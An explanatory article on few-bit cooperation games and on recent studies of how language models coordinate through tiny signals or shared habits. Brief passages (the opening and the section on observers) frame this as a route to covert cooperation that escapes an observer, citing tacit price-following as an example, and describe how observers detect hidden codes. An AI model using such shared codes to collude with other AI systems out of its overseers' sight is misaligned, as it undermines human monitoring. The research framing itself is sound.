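# Cooperation games in which AI models exchange only a few bits

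## What a few-bit cooperation game is

A few-bit cooperation game is a game in which two or more players win or lose together, know different things and can send each other at most a few bits of information. The signal may be a light switched on or off, or one symbol from a short list, and some versions allow no signal at all. Philosophers and economists began using such games in the 1960s to explain how people come to share customs and languages. Researchers now give them to AI systems, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

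A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A channel of only a few bits leaves no room to discuss a plan. If two models still act together, they either arrived with a shared way of acting or built one during play, and an experimenter can try to find out which. A practical worry is that models that can coordinate on a few bits may also be capable of covert cooperation, which means acting together through signals or shared habits meant to escape an observer's notice.

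### The signalling game and its arithmetic

The basic model comes from a puzzle about language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but people couldn't have agreed on the first words without already having a language. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis tried to show how conventions could arise without such an agreement. Part of his answer was a small game, which Brian Skyrms states in its standard form in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008).

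The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. One of n facts is drawn at random, with all equally likely in the simplest case. The sender sees the fact and sends one of n signals, which have no meaning in advance. The receiver sees the signal, but not the fact, and picks one of n acts. Each fact has exactly one right act. Both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

A code is a rule that assigns signals to facts, or reads facts back from signals. It is perfect if every fact has its own signal and the receiver reads each one correctly. With n facts and n signals, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, because the first fact can take any of the n signals, the second any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. All perfect codes score the same. With two signals, the two perfect codes are "on" for the first fact and "off" for the second, and the reverse.

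Channel capacity is the most information a signal can carry. Without noise, it equals log2 of the number of distinct signals, which here is exactly enough to name the fact. But if each player picks a perfect code at random, without consulting the other, the probability that their codes match completely is 1/n!, and their average score is 1/n. This is the same score the receiver would get by guessing without seeing the signal, because the receiver is equally likely to decode any signal as any of the n facts.

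| Facts and signals (n) | Bits per signal (log2 n) | Perfect codes (n!) | Chance that two random codes match | Average score | Bits needed to name one code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 1/24 | 1/4 | 4.58 |
| 8 | 3 | 40,320 | 1/40,320 | 1/8 | 15.3 |

The hard part of the game is agreeing on a code, since sending a signal is easy. The last column shows how hard agreeing is. With eight signals, one round carries 3 bits, but telling a partner which code to use would take about 15 bits, or more than five rounds.

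Averaging results over many pairs can mislead. With two signals, a pair that chose at random either wins every round or loses every round, so the pooled results would show 50 percent and look like noise. The 1/n baseline also assumes that all facts are equally likely. If one fact holds 90 percent of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always bets on that fact scores 0.9.

### Codes that stick below perfect

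Players can also settle on a code that works only part of the time. For example, with three equally likely facts and three signals, A, B and C, the sender might use A for fact 1, B for both fact 2 and fact 3, and never use C. The receiver responds to A with act 1 and to any other signal with act 3. The players then succeed on facts 1 and 3 but fail on fact 2, for a success rate of two thirds.

Neither the sender nor the receiver can do better by changing strategy alone. When fact 2 comes up, the sender has no signal that would produce act 2. When the receiver sees B, two facts are equally likely, so switching to act 2 would gain exactly as much as it loses. To do better, the sender must start using C for fact 2 and the receiver must start responding to C with act 2 at the same time. Skyrms calls such a state a partial pooling equilibrium. An equilibrium is any combination of strategies from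 which no player gains by changing alone.

The players can escape the trap when a signal is idle. C never arrives, so a receiver who drifts towards answering it with act 2 doesn't lower the score, and the sender can then start using C for fact 2. The partial pooling that persists uses every signal, as Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014). In the example, A and C would both signal fact 1, while facts 2 and 3 still share B. The score is still two thirds, but a receiver who tries a new response to C now loses the rounds in which C meant fact 1.

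The same score can instead result from having too few signals. With three equally likely facts and only two signals, the best possible success rate is two thirds. In general, m signals for n equally likely facts allow a success rate of at most m/n when m is smaller than n. It is therefore worth checking the number of signals before concluding that a pair of players coordinates poorly.

### What trial and error can achieve

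Finding a perfect code for two facts takes very little intelligence. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studied players who choose only by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each fact, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for each act. In each round, the sender draws from the urn for the current fact and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Both put their balls back. After a win, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it came from. After a loss, they add nothing.

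These players have no model of a partner, let alone a language. Argiento and colleagues nevertheless proved that, with two equally likely facts, the share of rounds won tends to 100 percent with probability 1, and the pair is equally likely to settle on either of the two perfect codes.

With more facts, the guarantee no longer holds. Simulations suggested that urn players with three facts and three signals could end in partial pooling, but the 2009 paper left the question open. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) shows that, for any number of facts and signals, the expected score rises on average and converges, but with positive probability the players end in a partial pooling code. Skyrms reports a similar pattern for evolution, modelled as a population in which strategies that score above average spread. With two equally likely facts, almost every starting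 population reaches a perfect code. With three, a non-negligible share of starting populations ends in partial pooling, and with two facts of unequal probability, some populations end with receivers who ignore the signal. A small rate of random mutation can help, but not always.

These results describe where play ends up as the number of rounds grows without limit. They don't cover how fast play converges, and Argiento and colleagues note that convergence can be slow, so the results are a poor guide to what a model should manage in twenty rounds. They do show that a perfect two-signal code, found after long play with feedback, is no evidence of reasoning about the partner.

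### Where a shared code can come from

Players in a few-bit game are, by design, unable to agree on a code beforehand. Lewis mentions people in the same position, among them "conspirators being shadowed". The players can still reach a convention, which is a code or choice that all of them follow because they expect the others to, even though another would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example.

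Lewis's full definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), requires everyone to conform, expect the others to conform, and prefer to conform if the others do. There must also be an alternative they could have followed on the same terms, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics have attacked nearly every clause. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, so its arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on what people believe. Burge's reading is more useful for artificial players, because the urn players' code is arbitrary even though they expect nothing. Experimenters can test whether a language model would change its code if its partner did, without settling the hard question of whether it "expects" anything.

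Players who cannot talk can still arrive at a convention through a focal point, an option that stands out, so that each may expect the other to choose it. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling gave people unfamiliar coordination problems and no way to communicate, and Lewis reports that they often did much better than chance. The option they converged on could even be uniquely bad, as long as it was unique in some way that each would notice and expect the other to notice. Similarly, the n! perfect codes all earn the same score, but players are not equally likely to choose each one. "Light on" is a more natural guess for "yes" than for "no", so two players who both see that already share a perfect code when the two-signal game starts.

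Common training is a different route to a match, though the result can look the same from outside. Two systems shaped by the same data may pick the same code out of habit, without considering what the partner will find conspicuous. In an example from Lewis that fits language models well, one person tells another a story about people who got separated in the subway and met again at Charles Street. Later the two of them get separated in the same way, and both go to Charles Street. The story need not be true for this to work. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so they share many such stories, and a match between two models on a first attempt may reflect shared training text as much as strategy.

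The third route is repeated play with feedback, in which earlier successes serve as precedents. The urn players use its simplest form. Players who look for a rule may find that a precedent fits more than one. Suppose Ann phones Bob, the line drops, and Ann calls back. The next day Bob phones Ann and the line drops again. Ann should dial if the rule was "Ann calls back", but Bob should if it was "the original caller calls back". The first success fits both rules, so the players need more rounds in varied circumstances to decide between them. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, residents settled on having the original caller call back.

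### Strangers, copies and training partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without earlier rounds or an agreed code. Since the partners can't learn from repeated play, they can coordinate only through focal points or common training. To tell these two apart, researchers compare self-play, in which a player is paired with a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which it is paired with an independently developed partner.

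The urn theorem shows why a high score between partners who learned together doesn't predict how either would do with a stranger. Two pairs of urn players can learn the two-signal game separately until each pair wins nearly every round, then swap receivers. Half the time, both pairs will have learned the same code, and the new pairs will keep winning. Otherwise, they will lose nearly every round. The new pairs therefore average 50 percent, the same as a receiver who sees no signal, while the original pairs approach 100 percent.

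Copies have an advantage over even familiar partners, because a sender can ask how it would read a signal itself, and a receiver that is a copy will probably read it the same way. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) traces this method to simulations by John Batali in 1998, in which each sender used its own comprehension to predict the receiver's response. The limiting case is a player who coordinates with itself over time. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions in the philosophers' sense, meaning arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. A model that leaves a mark for a later copy of itself is in much the same position.

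Zubek and colleagues' survey includes a 2007 experiment by Dario Floreano and others in which robots evolved ways of signalling by light while they looked for food and avoided poison. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, gave modern neural networks an early one-bit game, based on a riddle about prisoners and a light bulb. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, into a room with a bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on, may switch it, and may declare that every prisoner has now visited the room. A correct declaration frees everyone and a wrong one kills everyone. Teams of three and four networks learned to play this well with the bulb as their only channel. The bulb also served as a memory, since it stayed as one visitor left it until the next arrived. But the networks had trained together,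 and one of the two training methods passed corrections from the receiving network back to the sending one, so the result doesn't show whether networks trained separately could cooperate this way. Within two years, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had networks playing Lewis's game with raw images as the facts.

When such networks fail, the error can have two sources. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the players' total error splits into an information part, which is the uncertainty about the fact that remains even for an ideal reader of the signal, and a mismatch part, which is the gap between that ideal reader and the actual receiver. If the sender and receiver each use a perfect code chosen at random, any error is mismatch, because each signal picks out one fact but the receiver may decode it with a different code. In partial pooling with three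 facts, the error is all in the information part. Two thirds of the rounds leave one bit undecided, an average loss of 0.67 bits out of 1.58, and no receiver can recover it. To measure the two parts, Rita and colleagues freeze the sender and train a fresh receiver on its signals. The fresh receiver's remaining errors count as lost information, and the original receiver's extra errors count as mismatch. In the standard training set-up, they found that pairs tended to agree on the objects they had trained on and to agree less well on new ones.

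### What an experimenter has to decide

Results from these games depend on a few design choices. The number of signals limits how much a player can communicate in each round. Silence counts as a signal, so a player who can either flash a light or do nothing has two. Capacity adds up over rounds, so ten rounds with one light allow up to ten bits. Skyrms shows that if only one of the two signals carries a penalty, there are equilibria in which the sender always uses the other and the receiver learns nothing.

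Games differ in how much feedback they give. The urn players learn only whether they won. With two facts, that is enough to work out the right act, but with eight, a loss rules out one act and leaves seven. Feedback is useful only if players can draw on earlier rounds, and a language model that starts each round afresh can't do so unless the experimenter includes a record of those rounds in its instructions. A model paired with a copy of itself may coordinate through shared habits. Pairing it with a model from another developer removes some of those habits, but the two models' training text still overlaps.

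What the players are told and how the game is scored both affect how they play. Schelling's subjects knew that everyone had received the same instructions, which gave them grounds to reason about each other. Hu and colleagues remark that players in the signalling game need not know they are communicating at all. If a prompt announces a partner, describes the scoring and suggests devising a code, the players have less to work out themselves. In one of Lewis's examples, a successful match scores 3 and a failed attempt loses 26, while a cautious option scores 1 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. A sensible player should then attempt the match only if more than 90 percent sure that the partner will too.

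Finally, the game may have an observer. In the plain signalling game an observer does no harm, so the players can use the most obvious code. If they have a reason to hide, that code becomes a risk, because the observer can guess it too. Lewis's companies that want to keep prices level face a version of this problem. An explicit agreement would be an illegal conspiracy, so they fall into the habit of following one firm's price changes, and an investigator will find no agreement because they never made one. An observer who sees only the signals in a few-bit game also learns little, since any of the n! codes could have produced them. An observer who also has a record of the facts can test whether signals and facts vary together, for instance by estimating their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one tells about the other.

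## Matching choices with no signal at all

In the simplest few-bit game, the channel carries zero bits. Two players see the same list of options, each chooses one without learning the other's choice, and both win if the choices match. This game is a control for every game that has a signal. If two models agree 80 percent of the time with no channel, 80 percent agreement with a channel is no evidence that either of them sent anything.

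The no-signal control matters even in games where the signal clearly carries information. In the signalling game the fact is random, so the receiver can't infer it from a shared habit, but the players may already share a habit of reading the signal the same way, which gives them a code. Suppose two copies of a model each read "light on" as "yes" with probability 0.9 and as "no" with probability 0.1. Their codes match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for players who choose at random. A pair that wins from the first round has therefore used the light to communicate the facts, but may not have worked out a code during play.

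### Measuring agreement

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave matching games to more than 20 models. They took the questions from a 2010 experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions come in sets of 14, and each question is a short list of options. About 50 people answered each set in the original experiment.

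The players answered under three instructions. Under "pick", they chose an option, and no one else's choice affected their score. Under "guess", they tried to name the option a partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners scored if they chose the same option. Aharon and colleagues told the models that their partner was another language model. They put the options in three random orders and ran each question 30 times in each order, for a total of 90 runs per question.

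Aharon and colleagues measure matching with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. If n players answer and m_j of them choose option j, the index is the sum of m_j(m_j − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). For example, if ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options, the index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4. Matching is easier with fewer options, so they multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 1.2 here. This normalised index averages about 1 when players choose at random and equals the number of options when they all agree.

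### What models agree on

The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| Question set | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
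| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People who chose only for themselves agreed little more often than chance. When they had to match a partner, their score rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's rose by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. Most of the models' agreement was already present when they weren't asked to match, which suggests habit more than strategy.

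Models within a family agree more than models from different families, because their answers vary less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, the models coordinated about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The family scores somewhat overstate how well different models coordinate, because some pairs compare two answers from the same model (about a third of pairs when three Llama models are pooled equally), while the human scores compare different people.

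Option order also accounts for some of the agreement. Models often chose the first option on the list, on the grounds that another model would probably do the same. People rarely do this, and it only works if both players see the same order. But with only three orders in use, a player that always chose the first of five options would still score about 1.6, even if each order began with a different option. That is not far below some of Qwen's averages. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) has two models try to choose the same word from a list of four, and removes the order cue by showing each model the list in its own random order.

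In Nottingham, the models also did worse because they favored central options, meaning those with the other options arranged symmetrically around them. People there responded to a wider range of features, such as whether an option was unique or extreme.

People and models differed most on three Nottingham questions. When the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the choice was between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people went for Florida and the models mostly took whichever came first. Among five prizes, people chose "win money" and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models leaned towards "win chocolate" and scored 2.71, slightly less than their 2.8 under "pick", when they weren't trying to match anyone.

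Models can also find a focal point that most people would miss. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number. This works if the partner also looks for primes.

### More reasoning and better hints

Aharon and colleagues tested whether more reasoning improves scores, using OpenAI's two GPT-oss models, whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. More effort did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list anyway.

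A "culture" prompt worked better. For the Nottingham questions, it placed the model in Nottingham and instructed it to choose as a person from there would. Under "guess" and "coordinate", it also replaced the model's partner with a person from Nottingham. On the question about days and times, the models then chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 under "coordinate". Qwen's average under "coordinate" rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam, but only from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. Since the prompt changed both the cultural setting and the partner, the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

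The prompt didn't help with the five places, but advice to choose an option entirely different from the others did. It led the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They scored 2.86 under "coordinate", almost the same as the people who had favoured Florida (2.88). Cultural knowledge could distract the models at high reasoning effort. On the question about years, for example, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

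Two groups can each agree perfectly and still fail to coordinate with each other. If every person chooses money and every model chooses chocolate, both groups get the top score, but a person and a model never match. Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and the larger GPT-oss model to measure this effect. In the "coordinate" condition in Nottingham, the mixed group scored 0.87 lower than people alone, or 0.49 lower with the culture prompt. A mixed group still contains pairs of two people and pairs of two models, so a person paired with a model would match even less often than the group as a whole.

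How similar models from different developers appear depends partly on what they are compared with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. They argue that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for that. A few-bit game needs an equally demanding baseline, in which the same models face the same choice with the channel blocked, rather than one in which two players choose at random.

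### When players must choose differently

In tasks that reward players for making different choices, a shared habit does harm. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested models on the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. On each turn, a philosopher can grab the left or right fork, put down any forks, or wait. If all five grab the left fork at once, each ends up with one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

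Five models played this game against copies of themselves, moving at the same time and exchanging no messages. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 percent. Players making random legal moves deadlocked in 13 percent. Each model played 20 or 30 games, too few to distinguish GPT-5.2 from random play.

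When the philosophers took turns and each saw the result of the previous move, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked. Claude still did in 60 percent of games and Grok in 25 percent, mostly because they kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as a deadlock. Some of the failures in the simultaneous game may therefore have come from too much waiting rather than from the philosophers all making the same grab at once.

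Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini, the model that failed most often. Deadlock disappeared when even-numbered philosophers had to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, and also when the prompt asked philosophers to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing. Asking them to think about what the others would do reduced deadlock to 5 percent. Three rounds of messages before each move eliminated it, but a single round left it at 87 percent, probably because players who reason alike also announce the same plan and have no chance to revise it after only one round.

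These deadlock rates also depend on the number of philosophers. With ten, Gemini's rate fell from 90 to 10 percent without any other remedy, and random players no longer deadlocked.

### Why one habit causes both results

Suppose two players choose independently from K options, and each chooses option k with probability p_k. They match with probability Σp_k², which the coordination index estimates, and differ with probability 1 − Σp_k². A habit that raises one of these probabilities lowers the other by the same amount. The two copies that read "light on" as "yes" 90 percent of the time, for example, match in 82 percent of cases and differ in 18 percent.

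Two players can guarantee a match by always choosing the same option, but they can't guarantee different choices if both choose with the same probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that, with K options, the probability of differing is then at most 1 − 1/K, which players reach by choosing evenly at random. With two options, the limit is one half. If two players must divide eight targets between them, taking two different ones at every step, their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 percent.

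Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a Qwen3.5 model ten steps to collect eight targets. When both copies had to choose a target at the same time to collect it, they succeeded in 96.7 percent of episodes. When exactly one had to choose it, they succeeded in 40.7 percent. After Yuan and colleagues reversed the list that one copy saw, success fell to zero when both had to choose the target and rose to 94.7 percent when exactly one had to. Each copy still tended to start with the target that stood out in its own list, but that was now a different target for each copy.

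Reasoning about the partner only partly solves the problem. When Yuan and colleagues had each copy predict the other's choice and respond to it, success at splitting up rose to 72.7 percent, but success at meeting fell to 86.7 percent. Two copies trying to avoid each other may both switch to the same choice.

People sometimes solve the problem by having some players do nothing. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which each player submits a number and the total has to hit a hidden target. After each round, everyone gets the same feedback, such as "too high by 30". If three players all subtract 30, the total falls by 90 and overshoots. Groups of models typically overcorrected, while groups of people corrected by less than the full error. In groups of 10 to 17, about a fifth of the people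 kept the same number throughout a game with this kind of feedback and left the others to adjust, but no model did this.

A more reliable solution is to give the players something that tells them apart. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reasoning procedure in which each copy works out whether a target needs one player or both, then divides the work by role. With randomness switched off and identical descriptions, copies using the procedure split up successfully in 0.7 percent of episodes. Labelling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7 percent, and "Leader" and "Follower" to 100 percent. Either pair of labels amounts to one bit, supplied by the experimenters rather than sent by a player. The copies also needed a shared way of interpreting that bit, since without the procedure, those labelled Leader and Follower never succeeded with randomness switched off.

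A game that is meant to have no channel can still contain such a bit. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games with no messages, and rotated the option labels to cancel out any preference for the first option. When the copies had to differ, several smaller models came close to the worst possible result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, on a scale where 0 is a standard benchmark for uncoordinated play and 1 is the best joint outcome. With only two options, copies that choose with the same probabilities can't score that high, because they differ at most half the time. But the copies were playing as Player 1 and Player 2, and those numbers may have been enough to make them choose differently.

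## The Cat and Dog game, played with one light bulb

In Cat and Dog, two players, Alice and Bob, stand on opposite sides of a wall. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. Alice moves first and can quit, which ends the game with 1 point for the pair. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal too. Or she can send Bob one bit, at no loss of points, by turning on a light bulb on his side or leaving it off. Bob then either names an animal, which scores 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5 points.

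Hu, Lerer and colleagues devised the game in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) for neural networks that learn by trial and error. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues put the rules into words for language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). They told each model in its prompt that it would play with independently developed partners and should try to score well with them.

### When the light is worth using

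If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, a guess is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average.

| What the pair does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 5 |
| Alice quits | 1 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob quits | 0.5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses | 20p − 10 |

Alice should use the light rather than remove the wall only if p is above 0.75. Once she has used the light, Bob should guess rather than quit if p is above 0.525. Alice therefore needs to be much more confident in the code than Bob does.

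Two perfect codes exist, "on" for cat and "on" for dog, and a pair that shares either one scores 10 every time. Strangers have no reason to prefer one code to the other, so p is 0.5, a guess scores 0 on average, and Alice should remove the wall. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with the same logic but no signal. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one with a different score, so both players can pick it and score 0.9 every time.

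Using the light can be the better choice if the partner is a copy with the same habits. If both copies favour the same code and each uses it 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, they match in 82 percent of cases and average 6.4. If each uses it less than about 85 percent of the time, removing the wall is better.

As the payoffs suggest, networks trained in pairs adopt light signals that often fail with strangers. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained ten pairs separately and then matched every Alice with every Bob. About half of the combinations scored 10 and the rest scored minus 10. Their alternative, off-belief learning, trains each player to treat all past moves as random while expecting sensible play from then on. A light set at random carries no information about the animal, so Bob has no reason to guess from it, and Alice does best to remove the wall. Networks trained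 this way scored 5 with both partners and strangers. Expecting future moves to be random too is overly pessimistic. Networks trained on that assumption quit for 1, because a random Bob would guess at random even after seeing the animal.

### What the models did

In one game that Hayler and colleagues describe, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code, but reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" would mean cat. It also considered removing the wall, but decided that "a potential 10 is much better" than a safe 5. GPT-5.2 saw that the light was on and concluded that "the natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog. It never considered quitting, and the pair lost 10 points. Because Gemini used its code consistently, it did well when paired with itself but badly with other models.

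To test how stable these choices are, Hayler and colleagues put each model in a fixed situation, such as Alice seeing a cat, and asked for its move 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog. A light that is always on carries zero bits, so Bob can do no better than chance. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time and otherwise tended to turn the light on. As Bob, Qwen3-Max guessed cat when the light was on and dog when it was off, while Ministral mostly guessed dog when it was on and quit when it was off.

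These models may leave the light on for both animals because they decide one move at a time. Whichever animal Alice sees, she can decide that "on" stands for it without considering what she would do if she saw the other. In 100 games between copies of the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and 53 percent of its games ended at zero or below. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5, no better than a player who always removes the wall, and 9 percent of its games ended at zero or below.

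Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe answer. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they quit if they saw only the light. They seem to have found this answer by reasoning, because both played markedly worse when Hayler and colleagues switched off their step-by-step reasoning. But more reasoning hurt GPT-5 mini, whose average fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, as longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared code that didn't exist.

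Three newer models did better with more effort, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often each one removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. These figures cover only Alice's side and count "on" and "off" together, so they don't show whether the newer models' signals followed a code that a copy of the same model could have read.

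Hayler and colleagues also ran a small cross-play test with four models and five games per pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall every time it played Alice and scored 5 with every partner, even though its predecessor had kept using the light. With the other models as Alice, the average scores were 3.25 for Grok 4.5, 3 for GPT-5.2 and 2 for DeepSeek V3.2. Only Alice has to notice the problem, because any model playing Bob can name the animal once it can see it.

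### Same game, different words

Hayler and colleagues then changed the wording but not the payoffs. In one version, Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off. In another, they translated all the rules into German, as might happen if two agents used the same website in different languages.

With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often. This makes sense if they had treated "on" and "off" as a natural code, because red and blue have no obvious link to cats and dogs. But the small models that had found the safe answer removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice, and even more often in German. Quitting is never Alice's best move with a competent partner, so the model lost points just because the language changed. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending uninformative signals in every version.

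### When the partner is a copy

Gemini's success when paired with itself suggested a way for other models to earn the full 10 points. If each model has its own idea of the natural code, it only needs to know that its partner is the same model. Hayler and colleagues therefore told each model that its partner was another instance of itself.

The models took more risks but did not develop a reliable code. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. In nearly all other cases it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. If Bob guesses based on that light, the pair averages about 0.25 points a game. When Alice removes the wall three quarters of the time, the pair averages at least 3.75, even if the remaining guesses are no better than chance. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall for a dog only about half the time, down from more than 95 percent. As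 Bob, they also guessed more often and quit less often.

The instruction was reasonable. Sinishaw and colleagues also told each model that it was playing copies of itself, and most models beat the benchmark for uncoordinated play in matching games where the copies had to choose the same option. In those games, the copies face almost the same question, so a shared habit leads them to the same answer. In Cat and Dog, Alice has to treat two animals differently, and Bob, who faces a different question, has to apply her rule in reverse. A model can answer each question consistently without the answers forming a code. Copies do pass one bit successfully when they can write free text instead of switching a bulb.

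### Players that write their strategy as a program

In some tests, a model read the rules and wrote one Python function for Alice and one for Bob before play began. The functions then played without the model's help. Because the same model decides both how to set the light and how to read it, it can easily avoid the mistake of setting the light the same way every time.

Hayler and colleagues had five models write six programs each, then paired each Alice with a Bob from the same program, from another program by the same model, or from a program by a different model.

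| Model | Same program | Two programs, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The programs scored almost perfectly when paired with themselves and no better than chance when paired with other models' programs. The middle column is uncertain because each model had only three pairings, and one reversed code changes the result by almost 7 points. GPT-5.2's 9.54 is still striking, because the model had no reliable code when it chose moves one at a time, even after learning that its partner was a copy. When it had to plan for both animals at once, its separate attempts nearly always agreed.

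Many programs built their codes by listing the animals and the light's states in order, then pairing the first animal with the first state. Cat comes before dog in English, but the light's states have no single order. People say "on or off", which puts "on" first and pairs it with cat. A programmer who thinks of off and on as 0 and 1 pairs "off" with cat, and so does alphabetical order. In German, the order of the animals is reversed because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

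A shared order can be enough for programs to agree on a code when the labels allow only one order. In another of the paper's small games, programs written by different models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2. They averaged 9.5 points when the safe option was worth 8, so a blanket rule against codes would have lowered their scores.

Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In the semantic selection game, two players each pick a lever and try to match. One lever pays 1.01, and another pays less but carries a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, and the other models switched between the two.

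In a related game, the players must choose a code. Only Alice knows which of four columns counts. She sends Bob a two-bit signal by picking one of four rows, and Bob then picks a column. They score 1 each time if they both pair A with 1, B with 2 and so on, and 1.01 if they both use a less obvious code. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they score nothing. Claude chose the obvious code in three of six runs, so it was inconsistent about whether to pursue the extra 0.01.

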